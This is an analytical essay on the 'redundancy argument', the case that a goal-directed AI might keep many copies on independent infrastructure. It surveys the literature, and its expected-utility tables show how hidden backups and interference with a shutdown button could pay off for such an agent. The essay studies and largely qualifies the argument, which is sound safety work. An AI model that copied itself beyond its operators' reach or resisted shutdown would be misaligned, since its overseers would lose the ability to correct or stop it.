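# The redundancy argument: why a goal-directed AI might favour many copies on independent infrastructure

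## What the redundancy argument says and where it comes from

The redundancy argument in AI safety is that a goal-directed AI system has reason to protect its goal by keeping many copies of itself, on computers that no single accident or authority can stop all at once. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version in 2007, as part of a wider theory of what almost any capable agent would try to do. Later writers on AI risk have taken it up in several forms.

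The redundancy argument concerns a familiar reply to worries about advanced AI, that we can switch a system off if it misbehaves. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes "We can always unplug it!" as a common answer from roboticists to nervous onlookers. This answer works better for a single machine in a known room, with a plug someone can reach, than for a program that can be copied. If a second copy is running in another country on somebody else's hardware, it will keep running after the first is unplugged. A capable system could work this out as easily as its operators can, and it would then have reason to arrange for a second copy before anyone tries to shut it down.

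### Goals, reasons and copies

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses its actions by how well they serve some goal. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, defines an intelligent system in much the same way, and adds that it does not matter what the goal is or whether the system runs on neural networks or theorem provers. His recurring example is a chess-playing robot. Winning games is its final goal, the thing it pursues for its own sake. The robot needs electricity to win, so it has an instrumental reason to keep the power on, meaning a reason to do something because it helps achieve a final goal. A robot that proved theorems or made money would have the same reason. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defends the general claim, called instrumental convergence, that agents with many different final goals have reason to pursue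 the same intermediate goals, such as survival and resources.

The redundancy argument describes an AI as having goals and reasons, but it only requires the AI to act as if it had them. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Salib (2026) defends his own arguments in the same way. He allows that all such words may be metaphors, but holds that his arguments would still stand, because a system able to carry out complex plans in pursuit of its objective will act as if it had the mental states.

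A trained AI model consists of its weights, which are the learned numbers, and the software that runs them. A copy is any duplicate of this system. An instance is a running copy, and a backup is a stored copy that isn't running. An instance needs processors and power for as long as it runs, and somebody pays for both. A backup needs only disk space, but it does nothing until a person or another program starts it. A system with one instance and a thousand backups is therefore less safe than it sounds, since something has to detect that the instance is gone and start a backup.

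An AI model is easy to copy because its weights are a file. Copying the file doesn't require repeating the training that produced it. At two bytes each, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 19 minutes. The copy is also exact, because a computer can compare a short digital fingerprint of the copy with that of the original and resend any damaged data. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, which considers how values might persist over very long periods, treats copying errors as extremely unlikely even across millions or billions of years, provided the storage uses digital error correction.

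The copies are exact only at the moment of copying. Shulman notes in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that people could cheaply copy software emulations of human brains, and that the copies would then diverge. Copies of any AI system would also diverge if they kept learning after the split.

### The five premises

Laid out step by step, the argument has five premises.

1. The agent has a goal that its future action would advance.
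2. What must survive is something that pursues the goal, not this particular machine.
3. One event or one decision can end a system that sits in one place or under one authority.
4. Extra copies with independent fates lower the chance that none survives.
5. That gain exceeds the costs of the copies and beats other uses of the same resources.

The conclusion is that the agent has an instrumental reason to keep many copies on independent infrastructure. "Independent" here means that no single event or decision can stop all the copies. This applies to power supplies, accounts and legal control as well as computers.

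The chess robot satisfies premise 1 because there are always more games to win, and it can't win any of them once someone has switched it off. The premise excludes some goals. A system whose only aim is to deliver one proof this afternoon has no reason to keep running by evening. Philosophers have also questioned whether having a goal gives a system a reason to continue in as many cases as Omohundro and Bostrom suppose.

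Under Premise 2, a substitute can survive in the agent's place. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, the computer scientists Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) credit Omohundro with the point that a goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the agent still pursue it. This does not require those versions to run on the present hardware. *Survival Strategies* (2008), a mathematical treatment of indefinitely long survival, explicitly makes the same assumption, counting the survival of any one copy as success. On that condition, it finds indefinite survival feasible for a set of independent copies. It is harder for a single intelligent system, which must keep improving its odds by understanding its surroundings better and must also avoid destroying itself through its own modifications. Without the condition, the set loses its advantage. For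 example, a robot whose goal was for that particular machine to win at chess would gain nothing from an identical copy.

Omohundro accepts Premise 2 only with a reservation. In the 2013 text, he expects that replicated systems would still usually try to preserve themselves, because each is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of any other system's. On this view, an agent values a copy according to how confident it is that the copy will pursue the goal, so it may value the copy much less than itself.

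Premise 3 treats two kinds of threat as one, though they need different remedies. Fires, floods and disk failures are local, so keeping copies far apart protects against them. An operator's instruction, a court order or a cloud company's closure of an account can stop every copy under that authority, however far apart the copies are. Ten data centres on three continents are safe from any one fire, but if one company owns all ten, one instruction can stop them all. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when a single cause disables every copy at once, and shared ownership can lead to one just as a fire can.

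For the same reason, "independent" is the most important word in Premise 4. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, start from an entity that has a fixed chance of dying in each period and is therefore certain to die eventually. They point out that copies in different locations greatly reduce the total risk if each copy's chance of dying is independent of the others'. A second copy on the same disk is a kind of redundancy, but both copies are lost when the disk fails.

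Premise 5 does more than it seems to. The first four premises yield *a* reason to make copies, in the sense in which a householder has a reason to leave a spare key with every neighbour on the street. Whether the agent has most reason to do it depends on what the copies cost and on what else the agent could do with the money, computing power and secrecy they use up. Omohundro's own theory contains a rule for such cases. In the talk he gave at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, calls it the resource balance principle and explains it with the design of a body: if a slightly larger heart would do more good than slightly larger lungs, the lungs should give up some space, until the last bit of space does equal good in either organ. Write *U* for the agent's expected utility (how well it expects its goal to fare), *c* for the resources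 it puts into copies and *d* for those it puts into its best alternative, such as defending a single site. At the optimum,

∂*U*/∂*c* = ∂*U*/∂*d*.

An agent that follows this rule stops copying once the next copy would add less than the best alternative use of the same resources. General facts about goals can't determine whether that happens at two copies or ten thousand, so the "many" in the conclusion depends entirely on Premise 5.

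### Where the argument comes from

Omohundro's summit talk derives four drives from the economic theory of rational choice: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. He discusses redundancy under self-preservation, starting with duplication of the utility function, the part of the system that encodes its goal. If someone alters the utility function, the system will act in ways that are very bad according to its current goal. He therefore expects systems to replicate their utility functions and lock the copies in safe places, and he adds, "Redundancy will be very important to them." The companion paper, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007), lists replication among the effects of the self-preservation drive.

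Later writers more often cite Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*, which he posted in November 2007 and published in conference proceedings in February 2008. In its first lines, Omohundro (2008) warns that unless its designers take special care, a chess robot will resist being switched off, try to hack into other computers and "make copies of itself", and seek resources regardless of the danger to other people. He lists copying separately from resistance to shutdown and does not say there what the copies are for.

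Copies could serve either of two purposes, output or protection. In a later blog post, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reasons from output: if your goal is to play good chess and copies would let you play more of it, you should try to make copies. Only protection calls for independent infrastructure, since a thousand instances in one building can play as much chess as a thousand spread over the globe. A system that multiplies inside its own data centre may just be getting more work done, and its behaviour so far does not support the redundancy argument.

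Omohundro writes in the 2013 text that damage is typically localized in space, so systems will have a motive to spread their information across different physical locations. They can also protect themselves by replicating or by creating proxy agents, which are separate systems that promote the same goal. To get the most protection, they will disperse these copies or proxies in space, which makes the loss of any one "less catastrophic". This is very nearly the redundancy argument, but it describes only spatial dispersal, which protects better against a fire than against a court order. The redundancy argument also requires the copies to be independent of any single authority, and distance alone does not guarantee that.

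Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, added a political point to the argument in his book *The Precipice*. The passage appears in an extract published in the magazine Nautilus, *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020). Ord imagines an AI system that gains access to the internet and hides thousands of backups on insecure computers around the world, each ready to carry on if someone removes the original. He judges that the system would already be practically impossible to destroy because of the political obstacles to erasing every hard drive in the world that might hold a backup, which no one has the power to order. The system then takes over many more machines, acquires money and human helpers, and finally gains control over the future.

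Ord presents this scenario as an illustrative pathway and a lower bound on what might be possible, and he calls the wider case for existential risk from AI "clearly speculative". He also wrote in 2020 that no AI system of the time could do any of these things. The scenario offers limited support for the redundancy argument. It illustrates how hard scattered copies would be to remove, which is the benefit Premise 4 describes, but it assumes that the backups stay hidden and that something activates them at the right moment.

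*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of dangers from AI, warns that a system able to replicate on its own could spread across global infrastructure, hide its operations and resist attempts to shut it down. Forethought's discussion of lock-in instead describes redundancy as a way to preserve chosen values, because a local accident could not destroy every copy if they were stored in many locations.

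Redundancy is also only one of the properties that can make a system hard to unplug, and it helps to see it among the others. There are at least six:

- Rapidity: the system gains power faster than people can react.
- Imperceptibility: people fail to notice its power, or its harmful ends, until late.
- Robustness: the system has no single point of failure. Redundancy belongs here.
- Dependence: so much else relies on the system that switching it off would do wide damage, and those who would suffer resist.
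- Defence: the system can protect itself, whether by weapons, hacking, propaganda or legal standing.
- Expansionism: the system replicates or grows, and so becomes more robust as it spreads.

Enough of any one of these may suffice, so a system with a single copy could still be very hard to turn off. A system can also have redundancy without having sought it. Software engineers consider a single point of failure a serious fault and routinely build services that keep running when a machine loses power, so an AI product may well run on several sites because its makers wanted it to be reliable. The redundancy argument concerns the narrower question of whether the system itself would have reason to want this.

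### Reasons and predictions

An agent can have a reason to do something and still not do it. Omohundro's 2016 post gives only reasons, and states each drive as a conditional. For example, if you want to play chess well, and you cannot play once someone has switched you off, then you *should* try to stay on. Such a conditional can be true of a system that never acts on it. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) makes the same distinction, and denies that every AI system will try to protect itself merely because a system with a specific goal may have a reason to stay active.

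Elsewhere Omohundro predicts that the chess robot in his 2008 paper will resist being turned off and will make copies of itself. To get from the robot having a reason to do these things to the prediction that it will do them, he relies on a further theory, which he sets out in the summit talk. Suppose an agent prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. It will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up anywhere it likes better. Omohundro calls such a flaw a vulnerability, and argues that a system able to modify itself has an incentive to find and remove all such flaws. A system with none left must behave as a rational economic agent, which acts on its instrumental reasons.

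Even if the theory is right, the forecast covers only systems that examine and rewrite themselves, and Omohundro says in the 2008 lecture that they will remove an irrationality only if doing so is not too expensive. By "drives" he means tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and in the summit talk he grants that an agent whose top-level goals conflict with a drive need not follow it, though ignoring it has an economic cost. Some goals eliminate a drive altogether. Omohundro mentions the goal of turning oneself off, and LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds the goal of using as few resources as possible, which would be a reason against keeping many copies. *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2018) looks for deeper weaknesses in the framework, such as that human motives are messy and don't fit well into a division between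 final and instrumental goals.

The five premises are therefore not enough to predict that a particular system will disperse copies of itself. The system must also recognise copying as an option, be able to carry it out, and have no stronger motive or safeguard holding it back. Copying in a test is also poor evidence that a system has a goal to protect, because the system may be following an instruction or imitating stories in its training data.

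## Whether having a goal gives an agent a reason to keep going

Premise 1 of the redundancy argument requires only that the agent have a goal that its future actions would advance. Bostrom's 2012 paper contains the standard argument that such a goal gives an agent a reason to survive. Suppose an agent has a final goal that extends some way into the future. In many scenarios, the agent could make that goal more likely to be achieved if it still existed. It therefore has an instrumental reason to survive, even if it does not value survival for its own sake. Bostrom claims only that agents would care about surviving "to some degree" and under "a fairly wide range of conditions".

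Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis covers more than survival. It holds that certain things would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom wants a claim this general because he also believes that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. If a system might want only to count the grains of sand on an island, we can't predict its behaviour from what a sensible person would want, though we may be able to predict some of it from what would be useful for nearly any goal.

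The "therefore" in Bostrom's thesis joins two claims that the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, and Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue those things. Gallow illustrates the difference in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take, and he might well fail. Premise 1 needs only Goal Realization, applied to survival. Anyone who expects AI systems to copy themselves needs Goal Pursuit as well.

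### What the theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to prove parts of the thesis in simplified models. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), one of the earliest attempts, models a universe divided into regions, each of which is in some state. At each step, an agent assigns some of its resources to each region and acts there. Its actions may use up resources or produce more. The agent's utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the regions' final states, and it always follows the best available strategy.

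They define a cheap lunch as a way of acting in a region that returns whatever resources it borrows and at some point yields extra. Their example is building solar panels. If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, and a cheap lunch there would let it do better elsewhere than it could without the extra resources, then every optimal strategy draws resources from that region. If the agent does care about the region, the result still holds as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most the agent could lose there.

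This theorem is about resources and is less useful for analysing survival. The agent in the model is outside the universe it acts on, so nothing in that universe can destroy it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that this makes self-preservation "somewhat awkward" to analyse. Death could be added through a rule that the agent loses all its effective actions once certain regions enter certain states, but they call such fixes ad hoc. Copying is at least as awkward to analyse, because the agent has no location and so there is nothing in the universe to duplicate.

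Alexander Turner and colleagues give shutdown a more central role in *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (2021), which Thorstad sets out in detail. Their agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each, with later rewards counting for less. Shutdown is a state it can never leave. A state's power is, roughly, how well an agent could expect to do from there, averaged over the rewards it might have. Turner and colleagues then take any assignment of rewards and shuffle it among the states. They prove that a state with more futures open to it has more power than one with fewer under at least half of the shuffles, and that moving towards such states tends to be optimal in the same sense.

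In a toy example, an agent that cares mostly about the long run can either shut down for good or enter a room with two states and stay in either one. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these three states in six ways. Shutting down is best only when shutdown has the reward of 3, which is true of two of the six. If the room had nine such states and all ten rewards differed, shutting down would be best in a tenth of the assignments. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind tend to avoid shutdown. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

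Elliott Thornley's theorem of 2024 is about an agent that can influence its own shutdown button. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates it. The agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. Thornley makes six assumptions:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes X at least as much as Y and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
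- It prefers a higher chance of the better of two prospects.
- It doesn't mind if a gamble swaps one prospect for another that it likes equally well.
- It plans ahead by predicting its own later choices.
- It doesn't care in itself whether it has interfered with the button, only about what follows.

Thornley proves that such an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will reliably cause the button to be pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen afterwards.

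With expected utilities the reasoning fits on one line. Let *A* be how well the agent's goal fares if it stays on, and *B* how well the goal fares if someone presses the button. Let *g* be the chance of a press if the agent does nothing and *f* the smaller chance if it interferes. Interfering then gains the agent

[*fB* + (1 − *f*)*A*] − [*gB* + (1 − *g*)*A*] = (*g* − *f*)(*A* − *B*).

This is positive exactly when *A* is greater than *B*. Thornley's theorem doesn't assume that agents do better by their own standards if they stay on. An agent may want its operators to replace it with a better one working towards the same goal.

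### Does the reason survive in a realistic agent?

Thorstad's main objection is that agents may have more than one goal. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* he grants, for the sake of argument, that survival would help with some goal of the agent's, but the agent may also have goals that conflict with survival, such as respect for human preferences. To tell whether survival serves the agent's goals as a whole, we would need to know what those goals are, how much weight each has, and how the agent trades one against another. Bostrom's argument includes none of this information. In the companion paper Thorstad observes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

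A reason is still a reason when other reasons outweigh it. Thorstad's objection therefore weakens Premise 1 only slightly, but it considerably weakens any forecast based on that premise. It is also relevant to the weighing of benefits and drawbacks in Premise 5.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's last theorem gives a partial answer. An agent that cares about a region will still strip it of resources if the gain elsewhere is large enough, so a competing goal restrains the agent only if it carries enough weight. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) doesn't dispute their mathematics. He asks why we should expect the weight on human interests to be low, since in their model it comes from outside the agent, presumably from its designers, who could set it high. Instilling values by training is harder than setting weights in a model, so this doesn't settle the matter, but it shows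 that the disagreement is about how AI systems acquire their values.

In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to account for training in the mathematics. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any of the reward functions that would have made it perform optimally in training, and find settings where most of those functions favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad thinks this assumption is implausible. He argues that someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes doesn't need a separate lesson to know not to steal an unattended albino snake, and he cites evidence that current AI models generalise in much the same way.

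Thorstad also questions the counting in Turner's theorem by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move among but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that entering it tends to be optimal. A defender could accept this, but then shutdown avoidance would have an easy fix. The defender could instead reply, as Thorstad is inclined to, that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike and value them similarly. In that case, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents want, including in the toy case, where the one-in-ten figure came from drawing shutdown as one state and the room as nine.

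An agent that values shutdown most will shut down, even if most rearrangements of its values would have made it prefer something else. The number of such rearrangements matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with those values, and Turner's model includes no training process from which we could judge whether that is so.

Much of Thorstad's criticism targets a larger claim than Premise 1, namely that it is hard to build competent agents that will accept shutdown even when their actions would lead to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Many goals would be harder to achieve after such a catastrophe, so a defender of this claim must add either that the agent places no final value on things like human welfare, or that its other goals often outweigh them. The five premises of the redundancy argument don't need this addition,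 since an AI could keep unnecessary copies without harming anyone. But anyone who uses the argument to show that AI might end in disaster, as Ord does, has to make it.

Gallow grants much of what Thorstad contests. He supposes that a superintelligent agent, Sia, has desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what she would do. In his model, a set of desires assigns a number to every way the world might be, and the numbers for different worlds are independent. If Sia chooses among *n* acts, an act is convergent in a weak sense when she has a better than 1/*n* chance of choosing it. Most of Bostrom's list fails even this test. Gallow concludes that we shouldn't think Sia more likely than not to make choices that promote her own survival, because her desires are about the whole world, and a world without her is as likely to get a high number as a world with her.

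Gallow does find three biases: Sia will tend to leave less up to chance, to preserve her present desires, and to choose acts that give her more choices later. She tends to avoid chance because the value of a gamble is an average over its outcomes, and an average is seldom the highest value among the options. The bias towards later choices can coincide with a bias towards survival in a particular decision, but Gallow insists that they aren't the same.

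Defenders of the thesis have replied that it was always about whether the best plans usually include staying alive, rather than about single acts. If far more plans start with staying alive than without it, the best ones may well include it even when any two particular plans are evenly matched. Gallow accepts that the number of plans an early act opens up counts in its favour. But such plans also leave more to chance, which counts against them, and he has "no idea which of these biases will win out". Others object that an agent would surely value similar worlds similarly, so the values it assigns to them shouldn't be independent. Gallow answers critics of his way of distributing desires by saying he would like to hear what the right way is. That is a fair request, because claims about "most goals" mean little until somebody specifies a distribution.

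Gallow's result doesn't refute Premise 1, which covers only agents whose own future actions would advance their goals. Many randomly drawn desires don't fit that description, so he gives us grounds to question how many possible agents meet the condition, but he doesn't show that an agent which meets it lacks a reason to survive.

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that an act promotes a goal only relative to some alternative. Promoting a goal can't simply mean making it more likely than if the agent did nothing, because doing nothing can itself promote a goal. Suppose Artie will get a job as long as he does nothing further about his application. Doing nothing promotes his goal, though it can't raise his chances above what they would be if he did nothing. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none would promote almost any goal, but agents rarely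 face just those two options. Acquiring extreme resources rather than moderate ones does nothing for many goals, such as buying a stick of gum, for which a dollar is as good as a million.

Sharadin's main example is resources, but he says the argument can be adjusted for other dangerous behaviour. Survival seems a harder case for him, because an agent whose operators are about to switch it off faces a choice between going on and stopping. Copies are more like dollars, since one copy rather than none could help with a great many goals, while a thousand rather than ten would help with few. So his account mostly leaves Premise 1 intact but casts doubt on the "many" in the conclusion.

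The last objection concerns goal-content integrity, an agent's keeping its present final goals unaltered. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require it. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, so an agent that has dropped a goal isn't failing to do anything required of it. If this is right, an agent's reason to keep going lasts only as long as its goal does, and the agent could give up both without being irrational. Bostrom holds that the agent has a reason not to drop the goal in the first place, since it can foresee that the goal would then be less likely to be achieved. Gallow's finding of a bias towards desire preservation also favours Bostrom's view. The timing problem applies less to survival, because an agent that lets someone switch it off still has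 its goal when it makes that choice, and passes up a means to it.

### Resisting shutdown and having a copy elsewhere

All of these arguments are about whether an agent continues, and none of the theorems mentions copies. Thornley's set-up shows what copying would change. An agent that resists shutdown lowers the chance of a press from *g* to *f*. An agent with a copy elsewhere leaves the chance of a press as it was and improves what happens afterwards. Suppose the copy takes over with probability *s* and does as well as the original would have done. The value of a press rises from *B* to *B* + *s*(*A* − *B*), so for an agent that leaves the button alone the copy is worth

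*gs*(*A* − *B*),

less whatever it costs. Take *A* = 100, *B* = 0, *g* = 0.5, *f* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.9. Before costs, the agent's expected utility is then:

| | Leaves the button alone | Interferes with it |
|---|---|---|
| No copy | 50 | 90 |
| One copy | 95 | 99 |

Interfering with the shutdown button gains 40 for an agent with no copy and only 4 for an agent with one. If the agent with a copy would lose more than 4 in a struggle over the button, it should let its operators press it. Copying and resisting are largely substitutes, so an agent that has done one has less reason to do the other. Willingness to shut down is therefore weak evidence that an agent has no copies.

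The same gap appears in definitions of good shutdown behaviour. Thorstad describes the shutdown problem as designing agents that shut down when asked, don't try to prevent the request, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. A single instance of an agent could meet all of these conditions while a hidden copy was ready to start. An earlier list by Nate Soares and colleagues (2015) would rule this out, because it requires the system to preserve its programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it evolves. Thorstad quotes this condition but sets it aside as beyond his topic, although it is the most important one for the redundancy argument.

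### Three goals

Whether an agent has reason to resist being stopped, to copy itself, or to do neither depends on its goal. Gallow imagines that Sia's only goal is to deliver you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing new technology would be irrational for her, since you would wait longer for your milk. Copying herself could delay it too. If the errand takes an hour, the 19 minutes worked out earlier for copying the system may use up almost a third of it. If something stops her in one such hour out of a thousand, a perfect copy improves her chances of delivering the milk by at most a tenth of a percentage point. But if she is told to stop halfway to the shop, she has a reason to ignore the instruction, and ignoring it may not delay the milk at all. Experiments in which AI models carried on with a short list of maths problems after a shutdown warning involve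 similarly short-lived goals, so they provide little evidence about copying. Once the milk arrives, Sia no longer has a reason to resist or to copy herself, unless her goal was to keep the household supplied with milk.

Suppose an agent's goal is to restore a forest, which needs thirty years of planting and care. If each year brings a 5% chance that something ends the agent for good, it has about a 21% chance of lasting the thirty years (0.95 to the power of 30). Bostrom's argument is strongest in this case. Copying also looks attractive, because one backup can protect the agent for years. Resistance looks worse than it did for the milk, because thirty years of refusing requests to stop would mean lasting conflict with whoever supplies the power, and would not protect the agent from a fire in the machine room. Yet both reasons still depend on the difference between *A* and *B*. If human foresters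 would carry on the work almost as well, losing the agent would do little harm to the forest, and neither resisting nor copying would help much.

The third agent has the same forest to restore, but its goals include respect for its operators' wish to stop it. Thorstad compares such an agent to his dog, which would rather eat something it has found on a walk than leave it, but prefers to drop it once he asks. A request to stop is evidence that going on may turn out badly, so *A* falls, perhaps below *B*. The request also makes interfering with the button an act of defiance. An agent that minds defying people no longer satisfies Thornley's sixth assumption, so his theorem doesn't apply to it. Thorstad allows that a defender could claim advanced agents would care too little about human wishes for this to work, but the defender would have to argue for that claim.

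Copies raise a difficulty that the dog doesn't have. Suppose the agent places a backup beyond its operators' reach on Monday, and on Friday they ask it to stop. If it respects only the instruction given to this instance, it can stop while the backup starts up and carries on. The backup may not know about Friday's request or what prompted it, and will act on Monday's beliefs. If the agent respects the wish behind the instruction, it has a reason not to put a copy out of reach, even before anyone has objected. It still has reason to survive a fire, disk failure or theft so that the forest project can continue. But that gives it no reason to escape its operators' authority, because it can keep backups in distant places that they know about and can delete.

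## What has to survive: the machine, the model or the goal

A backup can take over planting the forest only if the agent's goal doesn't depend on which computer does the work. Premise 2 of the redundancy argument assumes that it doesn't. On that assumption, something that pursues the goal must survive, but it can run on any machine.

Suppose Omohundro's chess robot must choose between two futures. In one, its machine keeps running but its goal changes to playing checkers. In the other, someone crushes the machine, but an exact duplicate goes on playing chess in another building. If the robot's goal is for good chess players to be beaten as often as possible, it should choose the second future, because a machine that plays checkers would do nothing for that goal.

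Bostrom holds that for this reason goal-content integrity, meaning an agent's preservation of its goals, is "in a sense even more fundamental than survival". The reason applies only to final goals, so the robot can drop an opening that keeps losing. Bostrom accepts that humans seem to put survival first, but he thinks this is because survival is usually one of our final goals. Software that can move between machines and copy itself exactly need not place much value on any particular implementation.

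He also suggests that such agents might swap memories, download skills and rebuild their personalities until a population of them looked more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate persons. For some purposes, he thinks, it might be better to count "teleological threads", which are processes grouped by final values instead of by bodies, memories or abilities. Ten machines that plant the same forest for the same final reason would be one thread. If someone reprogrammed one of them to value timber, it would leave the thread even though its hardware hadn't changed.

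An agent can still have reasons to change its final goals, and Bostrom lists four. It might adopt promise-keeping as a final goal, in a way others can verify, so that they will make deals with it. It might change its goals because others care what they are. It may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Or storing part of its goal may use more resources than that part is ever likely to justify. Omohundro adds cases of duress, such as a defeated military system that accepts new goals because they keep some of the old ones and it would otherwise be destroyed.

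An agent under duress judges a proposed modification by the goals it has now. An agent whose goal is to plant trees should accept if refusing means no trees get planted and accepting means its modified version plants a third of them. If an agent has an unaltered backup elsewhere, it could accept even a complete rewrite of this instance with little loss to its goal, provided the rewritten instance didn't work against that goal.

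### How far an agent can trust its copies

Omohundro's reservation about Premise 2 was that replicated systems would still usually want to preserve themselves, because each is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. How much this matters depends on how the copies differ, and at the moment of copying they are identical. Any evidence the agent has of its own commitment, from its past conduct or from inspecting its code, applies equally to a copy that shares both. The agent needs another reason to trust the copy less, such as possible tampering, different instructions or different experiences since the split.

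Instructions matter a good deal for present AI models. *The Pando Problem*, an essay on what counts as an individual AI, points out that the same weights could support a polite, helpful character called Claude and a sneaky one called Fraud. An agent that sends its weights elsewhere without its instructions and memories can't be certain which character the copy will have. Omohundro's doubt is also reasonable for a running copy that has been out of contact for years, or for a proxy agent built on a different design.

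The concern that a copy may not share the original goal is much weaker for a backup made this morning. A stored file doesn't learn, so it may preserve that goal better than the running instance does. But if the running instance's goal has changed since the backup was made, starting the backup may no longer serve the instance's goal.

In his paper on brain emulations, Shulman describes a group that uses this stability deliberately. Its members could put copies of a saved emulation through psychological tests and staged situations until they clearly understood its loyalties. They could then agree to delete each working copy after a short time, before its values could diverge, and replace it with a fresh one. Here doubt about commitment gives an instance a reason to accept deletion, the opposite of what Omohundro expects. But Shulman is describing emulations that would sacrifice themselves for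 the group's shared aims. He expects self-concerned ones to prefer escape, however well tested their replacements were.

### Goals that mention the agent

For a robot whose goal is that there be more chess, a reliable copy is a full substitute, because any copy can serve that goal. A copy's games don't count if the goal is that the robot itself play chess.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) calls goals like this indexical. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it. The paper suggests that an AI trained to be helpful might similarly want to help the user itself, not just want the user to get help. Its conduct might not reveal which of these it wants. As long as there is only one chess robot, it plays the same games with either chess goal, so its games don't show what it would do if it had a copy.

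Copying a robot exactly doesn't preserve a goal that refers to the robot itself. When the duplicate starts up with the goal "that I play chess", "I" refers to the duplicate, so the two robots have different goals despite having identical code. If there is only one chessboard, they will compete for it. Bostrom's argument from goal-content integrity therefore gives an agent with this kind of goal no reason to make a copy of itself, even a perfect one.

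"I" could also cover more than one instance. Shulman cites the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that what matters in survival is psychological continuity. Shulman also cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer towards the view that the person dies. Philosophers disagree about this for people, so we can't assume that every AI would take the same view of its copies.

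An agent might count its future descendants as itself but not its siblings. Such an agent has a reason to copy itself, because both resulting instances will be its future selves. After the split, however, each instance sees the other as a sibling, so an instance facing shutdown doesn't count the other's survival as its own. Shulman points out that the agent can foresee this. If A is about to become B and C and cares equally about both, A will probably do best by its own preferences if B and C care equally about each other. A therefore has a reason to change their preferences in this way before they separate.

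An agent whose only final goal was its own survival would reverse Bostrom's ranking, and should change its goal to making paperclips if that would keep it safer. A self-concerned agent could still accept deletion if it cared enough about something else. Shulman compares an emulation to a soldier who would give her life for her country, and might do so repeatedly if copies of her could take up her projects.

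### What can stand in for the agent?

Even when a goal doesn't mention the agent, a copy can't always take the agent's place, and sometimes something other than a copy can. Suppose the agent in the forest example cares only whether the forest grows.

The value of a backup to an AI that wants to plant a forest depends on how likely someone is to restart it and let it plant. In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists, partly because some of its models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Keeping the weights leaves open the possibility of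 running old models again, but the company hasn't committed itself to acting on the preferences it records when it interviews them.

*Model weight preservation*, an essay on Anthropic's policy, questions whether storing a model's weights amounts to survival at all. If someone kept your DNA and later used it to create people who led flourishing lives, you wouldn't expect to wake up as one of them. The essay grants that weights encode a model's psychology, while DNA doesn't encode a person's, but argues that a psychological and genetic double of you in a faraway galaxy wouldn't be you either. An AI that identified with one conversation, or one piece of hardware, could therefore regard the promise to preserve its weights as irrelevant to its survival.

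The DNA argument shouldn't trouble the forester, because its goal doesn't depend on whether the backup is the same individual. The forester needs to know when the backup will start and what it will be able to do. A commenter in *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, an online discussion of the policy, proposes restarting old models from time to time to satisfy their self-preservation. That might suit an agent that wanted to run again, but running for an hour a month would help the forest only if the agent could plant trees in that time.

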